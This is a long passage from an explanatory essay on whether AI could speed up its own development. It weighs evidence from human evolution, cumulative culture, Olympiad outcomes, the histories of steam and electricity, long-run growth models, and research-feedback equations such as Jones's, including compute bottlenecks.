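The weakness in this argument is that evolution selects for numbers of offspring. If people preferred clever partners, being slightly cleverer could have led to many more children, so brains could have kept evolving even as each gain in problem-solving shrank. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree. Brains also seem to have stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. The evolutionary record is therefore good evidence that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve between apes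 and humans, but much weaker evidence about improvement beyond the human level.

Observer selection, the problem that Shulman and Bostrom raised about evolutionary arguments, is less serious for the passage from ape to human. If many burglars each had five hours to open five locks, and every lock took far longer than five hours on average, the few who succeeded would tend to have spent similar lengths of time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another. Similarly, if the evolution of intelligence included several such improbable steps, they should be spread across the billions of years of life on Earth. The passage from ape to human was so short that it is unlikely to have been one of them. Luck may have played a large part in producing animals as intelligent as apes, but probably a smaller part in what followed.

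Humans are the only surviving species to have made this transition. Yudkowsky counts that as further evidence for his view, because if each mental improvement had been harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up. By contrast, many species have evolved poison, and none has pulled far ahead of the others. But humans could also have pulled ahead because their knowledge kept growing while their brains stayed much the same.

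### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is among the best-known defenders of this rival explanation, which holds that humans owe their success mainly to *cumulative culture*, in which people learn what earlier generations knew, add small improvements and pass on the result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the outcome "smarter than us", since no single person could invent a smartphone or work out modern particle physics. People do not need to understand why a technique works, because if they copy whoever is most successful, good techniques spread and bad ones disappear.

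This makes population size important. Suppose that learners copy the best toolmaker they know, that most copies are slightly worse than the original, and that one learner in a hundred happens to improve on it. Among 1,000 learners, about ten in each generation will improve on the original. Among 50, there is a 60 percent chance that no one will, and the next generation will then have only worse tools to copy. A small, isolated group can therefore lose skills even if its members are as intelligent as their ancestors.

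After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, the islanders lost several complex tools. Henrich argued in 2004 that their population was too small and isolated to maintain the skills. If he is right, technology can decline with no change in intelligence. But Tasmania is a single case, and people may also stop making a tool because they no longer need it.

Human history supports the same conclusion. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, with brains about as large as today's, and for some 96 percent of that time nobody farmed. Technology, population and output all changed very slowly by modern standards. Human brains may have continued to evolve in smaller ways. Yudkowsky cites a claim that genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began, although he thinks much of it involved things like digesting milk and wheat. Even so, roughly modern intelligence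 was clearly not enough for rapid progress. An AI as intelligent as a person might also achieve very little without access to accumulated knowledge.

Psychologists have tested the cultural explanation by comparing children with apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and others concerned social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone or understanding what a person was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both.

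On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the trials right, and orangutans about 59 percent. Chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 percent and the apes between 33 and 36 percent. So the children were already much better at learning from other people, even though they did not start with a general advantage in reasoning.

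This striking result does not rule out that adult humans reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Herrmann and colleagues attribute most of what people later learn to do to growing up in a culture. But children's brains also continue to mature, and a test at one age cannot separate the two causes. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children.

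### What culture itself requires

People who emphasize the importance of intelligence can reply that only a certain kind of mind can accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that can transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and suspects that they still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. This is only a thought experiment, but researchers have also tested whether animals can build on one another's discoveries.

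In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. An animal or child had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial. Each stage gave a better reward than the last. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children, aged three or four, got increasingly attractive stickers.

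| Group | Hours with the box | Number taking part | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.5 | 35 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 30 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 53 | 22, then 18 a year later | 2 | 0 |

In a second experiment, the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of four further groups to complete all three stages. The other chimpanzees could watch this expert but did little better. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away stickers they had won. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received at least one of these kinds of help, while seven of the eight who did not complete even the first stage had received none.

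Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular, because a child can receive a spare sticker only if somebody nearby has already opened the box. The contrast between species is more convincing, but it supports both sides, since speaking, teaching and imitating are all things minds do. A change in the brain may have mattered so much because it allowed knowledge to accumulate. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees does not show how much a better brain would achieve by itself.

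Some researchers doubt that accumulation sets humans apart. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument that chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey also developed in stages, though nobody has directly observed that history. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They propose that human culture is unique in being open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of things. Open-endedness may depend on the ability to set new goals, combine ideas and reason by analogy. If it does, individual intelligence matters much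 more than the cultural account suggests.

The cultural account may also give a reason to expect more from AI, since developers can copy a trained system while each person has to learn from scratch. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only slightly past the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, with most of the possible gains still ahead.

He also considers the opposite possibility, that going from no shared knowledge to a little brought the great gain and going from a little to perfect sharing would add much less. He counters with the printing press, which made sharing easier long after people had learned to write and seems to have brought greater gains than writing had. That is some evidence that better sharing still helps, but so much else changed in the centuries after the press appeared that nobody can say how much of the progress printing caused.

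It is also unclear how much exact copying helps. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, argue that accuracy matters most. But Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked chains of people to build baskets from everyday materials that would carry as much rice as possible. Some participants could imitate or receive teaching, while others could only examine finished baskets. Those who only examined baskets copied less accurately, yet the capacity of their baskets improved just as much, although teaching produced sturdier ones. Baskets are simple, and accuracy may matter more when people cannot tell how something works by looking at it. Large populations help partly because their members try different things, which identical copies of one AI system might not do.

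### Individual ability and discovery

Comparing species doesn't show how much differences in ability matter once a culture exists. Chollet claims that an IQ above 130 brings no further scientific advantage, which implies that these differences soon stop mattering. The best evidence on the most able people comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary-school students with six problems and a maximum score of 42.

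Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They matched their scores to records of doctorates, publications, citations and major honours in mathematics, and compared people from the same country and the same year's competition. On average, each extra point went with

- a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics,
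- 2.6 percent more publications, and
- 4.3 percent more citations.

Ten extra points, slightly less than one standard deviation, were therefore associated with over a quarter more publications. Scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely as other graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

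*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), a later study that covers more sciences, reports that only about 1,000 people a year win Olympiad medals in mathematics and the sciences, but these medallists win 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes. About 3 percent of gold medallists in mathematics win such a prize, 60 times the rate among former MIT students.

These results count against the idea that ability stops mattering somewhere below the top of the human range. But they do not measure IQ, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a score reflects talent rather than practice. Training clearly plays some part. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial that offered some of 620 gifted students an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Students from the course who went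 on to the Olympiad did better on its combinatorics problems. Early success may also bring confidence and places at better universities, which would help later careers even if scores did not reflect talent at all.

Prizes also exaggerate differences in ability. A committee gives a prize to the person it judges best, so someone slightly better than every rival can win all the prizes while adding only slightly more to knowledge. Publication figures are less dramatic and probably a better guide to how much more an able person produces. But they don't measure how much faster a field advances because of that person, since someone else might have made the same discovery a little later.

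Mathematics may also reward individual ability unusually well, because mathematicians can often work without a laboratory. The 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins* matched 37,244 Olympiad participants to the winners of 126 awards. Former mathematics competitors had won 82 percent of the participants' prizes. Former chemistry competitors had won one prize and biology competitors none, though the biology contest began only in 1990. The draft also cites Finnish data on a wider population, where being in the top tenth for IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor by two to three percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1 percent. Agarwal and Gaule had earlier called the Finnish correlation significant but relatively weak.

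Their Olympiad study also shows how much talented people's output depends on their surroundings. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer mathematical publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Poorer universities, lack of money and the attraction of better-paid work could all contribute. The researchers roughly estimate that closing the gap for low- and middle-income countries would raise the whole group's publications by 10 percent and its citations by 17 percent.

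Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that human brains are all much alike, applies to the Olympiad competitors too. He notes that John von Neumann, whom many contemporaries considered the most intelligent person alive, had a brain less than twice the average size but produced far more than twice as much science as an average person. Evidently, small physical differences can lead to large differences in achievement. But neither the Olympiad data nor the comparison with chimpanzees extends beyond human ability. Nobody has yet observed a mind far above the human range in every kind of thinking, so neither source can show whether the returns to greater ability continue, grow or diminish beyond that range.

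## How AI compares with earlier transformative technologies

No mind far more intelligent than humans exists to study, but economists have measured in some detail how several earlier technologies transformed whole economies. If AI is unprecedented, people should be able to identify how it differs from those technologies.

### The test for a general-purpose technology

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions by its users. Electric motors saved some energy, for example, but manufacturers gained more by redesigning their factories around them. Such inventions increase demand for the basic technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it, and the improvement makes more inventions worthwhile. So every general-purpose technology involves a feedback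 loop between its makers and its users.

Steam power met the criteria slowly. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that steam engines of the early twentieth century needed over 90% less coal to produce the same power as those before James Watt's. Steam also led to railways and steamships. But as late as 1870, mining and cotton mills had almost half of Britain's steam power, and farms had hardly any. Electricity and computers met the criteria in different ways. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread through the American economy faster and more evenly than information technology, but the price of information technology fell much faster.

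AI also meets the criteria. It has improved quickly, and its uses were multiplying well before the current generation of models. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) examined scientific papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that machine learning research turned sharply towards applications after 2009. They expected much less from the older approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, where progress seemed to have stalled.

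Meeting these criteria does not make AI unique, since other economists have applied similar criteria to the waterwheel, the railway, the laser, the internet and mass production. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that history may not have been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some of these technologies are parts of a deeper change, as several new manufacturing methods of the 1920s were parts of electrification.

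### Inventing a method of inventing

A better candidate for what is special about AI is that it may be "the invention of a method of inventing", a phrase the economist Zvi Griliches used for the technique of breeding hybrid corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied why some American farmers took up the crop years before others. He fitted an S-shaped curve to its spread in each area, described by when the spread began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. The starting dates differed partly because no single hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had discovered a general technique, which crosses inbred strains in two stages, but they had to apply it afresh for each locality.

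In their analysis of AI, Cockburn and colleagues distinguish how widely people can use a technology from whether it changes how they invent. Industrial robots can replace labour in many factories without changing how anyone makes discoveries. Genetically engineered laboratory mice transformed medical research but are no use in designing aircraft. A few technologies have been both widely useful and a new way of inventing. People used lenses in spectacles, and later in the microscopes and telescopes that opened up new sciences. Digital computers are a more recent example, so AI would not be the first such technology. Cockburn and colleagues acknowledge, however, that economists understand very little about how such technologies develop.

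AI differs from most earlier methods of inventing because people can use it in AI research itself. The better corn that hybrid breeding produced did not make people better at breeding corn. Cockburn and colleagues did not make this argument, and they wrote when AI was mostly used for classification and prediction. Their main example was a company that used AI to predict which molecules might work as drugs. People still chose the questions, and the method worked only where they had large datasets. A machine that also chose the questions would be a larger departure from earlier research tools than the AI they described.

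### How long steam and electricity took

If AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, its economic effects may be large but slow to arrive. Crafts estimated steam's economic contribution by adding two effects: workers had more steam power to use, and the power itself became cheaper. At constant prices, the annual cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910, when Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower. The cheaper power therefore saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that is only about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

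The table gives Crafts's totals for steam, including railways, beside American figures for computers, software and communications equipment that he took from other economists.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
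| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The largest gains came about 80 years after Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains from factories moving closer together in cities. But he thinks these benefits came mostly after 1850, so including them would make the delay look longer.

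Electricity took about half as long. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. David and Wright put the factory figure at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what manufacturers did in the meantime. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. The big improvement came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the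 work, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

The effect on productivity was large once it came. David and Wright measure it using total factor productivity, which compares output with the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, this measure grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Manufacturers had waited partly because replacing factories that still worked would have lost money.

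Electricity was not the only cause of this surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers therefore had a new reason to reorganise work, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the money to build new plants.

Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000) answered in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, organisations and laws, which usually take decades to put in place. He was cautiously optimistic that the gains would come. Crafts later suggested that computers had raised productivity quite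 quickly compared with steam, and that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much more.

These delays matter mostly for the claim that AI will have enormous reach. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect similar delays, and they may be right, since a hospital cannot reorganise as quickly as it can install new software. But a weak effect in the early statistics would be poor evidence that the eventual effect will be small, because steam and electricity both looked unimpressive for decades.

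This kind of delay is less of a problem for the claim that AI will speed up its own development. The companies that would use AI for AI research are the ones that build it, and they do not have to wait for the rest of the economy to rebuild its factories. AI research could therefore speed up long before national productivity does.

### Why earlier tools did not run away

Many earlier technologies helped improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. A lathe with a more accurate screw can cut more accurate screws for the next lathe. Computers help design chips, so Naam and Vinding ask what would make AI different.

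Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Naam's observation that Intel, the chip maker, and other large technology companies have tended to grow more slowly, in percentage terms, as they get bigger. This is rather weak evidence about self-improvement, because a company's sales growth can slow simply because most of its potential customers have already bought the product. The history of the chips themselves is more useful. They improved exponentially for decades, but the percentage rate of improvement did not keep rising.

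1. A faster chip runs design software faster, so a team of engineers can do more in a week.
2. The work that software leaves to the engineers does not speed up, so it takes up more and more of the total time.
3. Meanwhile, each further doubling in performance takes more research than the last.
4. The company therefore needs more engineers. Better chips may earn the money to hire them, but they do not produce any new engineers.
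5. Progress continues at a steady percentage rate only while the research workforce keeps growing.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop like this with an elasticity, the percentage by which a technology's yearly improvement increases when the technology is 1 percent better and the number of researchers stays the same. If the increase is more than 1 percent, growth speeds up by itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1 percent.

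Suppose each 1 percent improvement in a technology makes the researchers who use it half a percent more productive. When the technology becomes four times as good, a fixed team of researchers adds twice as much each year as before, but the percentage growth has halved because the technology they are adding to is four times as good. Each researcher achieves more in absolute terms, but if improvements are proportional to the amount of research, the industry still needs twice as many researchers to keep up the old growth rate.

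AI could add a second loop by doing some of the research that improves it. This would change steps 2 and 4, because the technology itself could do the engineers' work. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI took over nearly all of that work, including deciding what to try, and if the number or quality of AI systems doing research rose fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. An AI system that wrote code very fast but left every important decision to people would play much the same role as chip-design software.

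Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy would soon become bottlenecks, so progress would depend on the whole economy. Whether intelligence could explode would then depend on whether the economy could. This objection is stronger against endless acceleration than against a shorter burst driven by better software.

### The long-run record of growth

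The world economy has sped up before, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation. Once someone has a useful idea, everybody can use it, so a larger population makes faster technical progress. Before about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, and better techniques mainly allowed more people to survive, who then had more ideas. Better technology therefore produced more inventors, a link that was missing in chip design.

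A short formula describes the possibilities:

growth rate = *s* × (size of the economy)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. If *B* is zero, the economy grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and the whole infinite series takes 2,000 years. For any value of *B* above zero, the economy becomes infinite in a finite time, as computer speed does in Solomonoff's argument.

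Kremer's figure for population was about 1. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used a curve of this sort to project that population would become infinite in 2026, a projection Thorstad cites as a warning. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they meant it as a joke, since they chose Friday 13 November for the end of the world.

David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, estimated *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. With that value, each doubling takes about a third less time than the last, and the series that begins with 1,000 years lasts a little under 3,200 years. His main technical contribution was to treat chance properly. A plague or a good century changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so the shocks accumulate. His model therefore gives a range of likely outcomes for each date instead of a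 single curve.

Roodman (2026), a later version, finds that most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In the model's projections, an economic explosion is almost inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the earlier work gave a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. At that rate, output would double in under three years. Standard projections put growth at 3 percent a year or less, at which output would take at least 23 years to double.

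In a paper from 2000, Robin Hanson instead described this history as a few long periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, then farming, then industry. The economy's doubling time stayed about the same within each period and became far shorter at each transition. Hanson inferred that another transition might come within a century and that the economy might then double every few days or weeks. Two earlier transitions are limited evidence for such a large conclusion.

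In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the evidence can support Roodman's smooth acceleration. If growth sped up gradually between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, that favours a general feedback loop. If it instead jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, each jump may have had its own cause. Historians have to reconstruct the population and output of the ancient world, and the errors are large enough to hide the difference between these two patterns. Garfinkel also draws on radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, which looks more like a series of jumps.

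In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel says he doesn't consider any of the neat alternatives the most likely. He guesses that growth in each era was hard to describe with any formula but stayed below some rough maximum. Roodman reasonably replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero would mean accelerating growth. He also points out that almost any curve can "fit" noisy data unless its author specifies what kind of errors to expect.

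However, when Roodman fitted his model only to figures up to 1700, it gave about a 10 percent chance of a result as extreme as the world's actual output in 1820. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend, using what it calls a very crude analysis. On balance, the record supports the claim that growth rates have risen enormously since prehistory, but provides little evidence of how smoothly they rose.

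One participant in the discussion suggests how steady growth could look like a jump. Suppose a fully automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. While it is tiny, it hardly affects total growth. By the time it makes up 10 percent of the economy, it adds at least 5 percentage points a year, and a year or two later about 10. Observers who looked only at total growth would see a sudden break, even though the automated part had been growing at the same rate all along.

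### Why growth stopped accelerating

Whatever happened before 1800, the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960, according to Slate Star Codex's *1960*. The usual explanation is that people began to have fewer children as countries became richer. For most of history, extra output had meant more surviving children, and eventually more people with ideas. Once families shrank, output per person and the number of professional researchers kept rising, but greater wealth no longer automatically made the population grow faster.

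This is a serious problem for anyone who simply extends the old curve. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from the history of total output and contains no information about birth rates or what computers can do, so it should not count as independent support for a forecast that powerful AI will arrive at about the same time. Roodman acknowledges in his 2020 paper that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics and with two centuries of fairly steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. If the model also includes natural resources that growth can use up, the explosion ends in a collapse. He takes the model's good fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, not that growth is bound to rise.

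AI workers might restore the missing link between a richer economy and a larger number of researchers. A richer economy could buy more chips to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries could make the economy richer still. A company would not have to wait twenty years for a new researcher to grow up, and a rise in income would give it no reason to want fewer researchers. This is the best historical argument that AI could do what electricity and the computer did not, because it identifies a specific part of an old feedback loop that AI might replace.

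The argument works only if AI can do nearly all the research that people now do, and if the number of AIs doing research grows faster than new discoveries get harder to make, as the human population apparently did for long stretches of the past. Chip factories also take years to build, so the loop through the wider economy could be much slower than one in which AI improves the software on the chips it already has.

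## When a self-improving process speeds up

Suppose an AI company stops buying chips and hands all its research to AI. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress speeds up if this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

The research organisation Forethought illustrates this with imaginary papers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half,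 and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth equation

Most models of this process adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

rate of new improvements = (research effort)^λ × (current efficiency)^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by current efficiency, which gives the percentage growth rate:

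growth rate = (research effort)^λ ÷ (current efficiency)^β

With a fixed team of human researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so growth slows down. To keep growth steady, the company has to hire. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Doubling the team doubles the top, and efficiency can then quadruple before the bottom has doubled too. Each doubling of effort therefore pays for two doublings of efficiency. In general it pays for λ ÷ β doublings, and this ratio is the returns to research, *r*. (When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the total effort so far doubles as often as the yearly effort, so *r* is also the number of doublings for each doubling of cumulative research.)

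Now let AI do the research. On a fixed stock of chips, AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Putting efficiency in place of effort gives:

growth rate = (current efficiency)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1), the growth rate rises as AI improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table illustrates this for λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

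| *r* | β | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | the same time | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | more than 500 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months.

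The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace also depends on λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a middle value of about 0.3 for the corresponding exponent, after allowing for the part of research that depends on computing power. If *r* is still 2, each doubling then takes 0.9 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about five years instead of 20.5 months.

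Progress could still be fast if *r* is below 1. Handing research to AI could bring a large initial jump in speed, because the company would suddenly have far more researchers. In one example from Forethought's earlier paper, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but AI still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

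Papers differ in how they use the letter *r*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ ÷ β but otherwise takes different values. The paper also points out that Jones's equation, applied this way, describes growth in the amount of AI labour and has no term for AI becoming more intelligent. It treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

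### Why no real process reaches infinity

There is a limit to what software can do with a given amount of computing power, and no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top scientist. Near that limit, even a huge research effort will not double efficiency again, so *r* must fall towards zero. Forethought models this by subtracting the same amount from *r* each time efficiency doubles.

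Suppose *r* starts at 2, λ is 1, and the limit is twenty doublings away, about a millionfold improvement. After ten doublings, *r* has fallen to 1, AI is a thousand times as efficient, and the doubling time has dropped from six months to about 18 days. Progress slows from there. Nobody knows how far away the real limit is, and Forethought acknowledges that returns might fall much earlier than this rule implies, or hold up until the limit is very close.

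The jump from exponential growth to infinity also comes partly from the choice of formula. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of efficiency. Efficiency eventually outgrows every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. So even good evidence that AI progress was accelerating would not show that it was heading for infinity in a finite time.

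### Multiplying and adding loops

Jones's equation assumes that λ and β stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition from elasticities, which they measure at a single moment and which may change later. In their main loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

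For example, suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent rise in capability makes AI find improvements 0.5 percent faster. This loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Existing methods also affect how easy it is to find new ones, which creates a second, direct loop. Its strength in Jones's equation is 1 − β, so if β is 0.5, it adds 0.5. The total is 0.9, and progress slows down. If AI became more useful in research, so that a 1 percent rise in capability made it find improvements 0.75 percent faster, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. When AI supplies all the labour in Jones's equation, the total is λ + 1 − β, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

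The links in a loop multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Even if every new algorithm made AI far more capable, the loop would contribute almost nothing if that extra capability hardly helped to find the next algorithm. Several loops can together produce an acceleration that none could produce alone, because their effects add. One such loop runs through the wider economy, where sales of AI pay for more chips.

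Another feedback loop can run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. Here, the number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small extra improvement grows over successive development cycles. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at its rival, which copies or learns from it. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the industry could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two companies.

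In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be very fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

### Computing power for experiments

The company with the fixed stock of chips can run more and more AI researchers, but they all need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the result depends on how easily AI labour can replace computing power in research. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*.

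- If the elasticity is above 1, the two are *substitutes*. Extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The condition for acceleration is still that *r* is above 1.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts towards the feedback. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and a labour share of one half, *r* falls from 2 to 1. Instead of racing towards infinity in 20.5 months, the company doubles its efficiency every six months.
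- If the elasticity is below 1, the two are *complements*, and a shortage of either holds back the other. Research effort eventually stops rising however many researchers there are, and the company is back in the position of a firm with a fixed human team. With β at 0.5, each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

In the last case, progress could accelerate only if improvements became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

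A natural objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. But old models may be a poor test of new ideas. Whitfill and Wu therefore also consider the case where only experiments close in size to the company's largest training run are useful. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments the company can run, because they make the experiments and the largest run more productive by the same proportion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

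Forethought suggests AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or work on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for an existing model.

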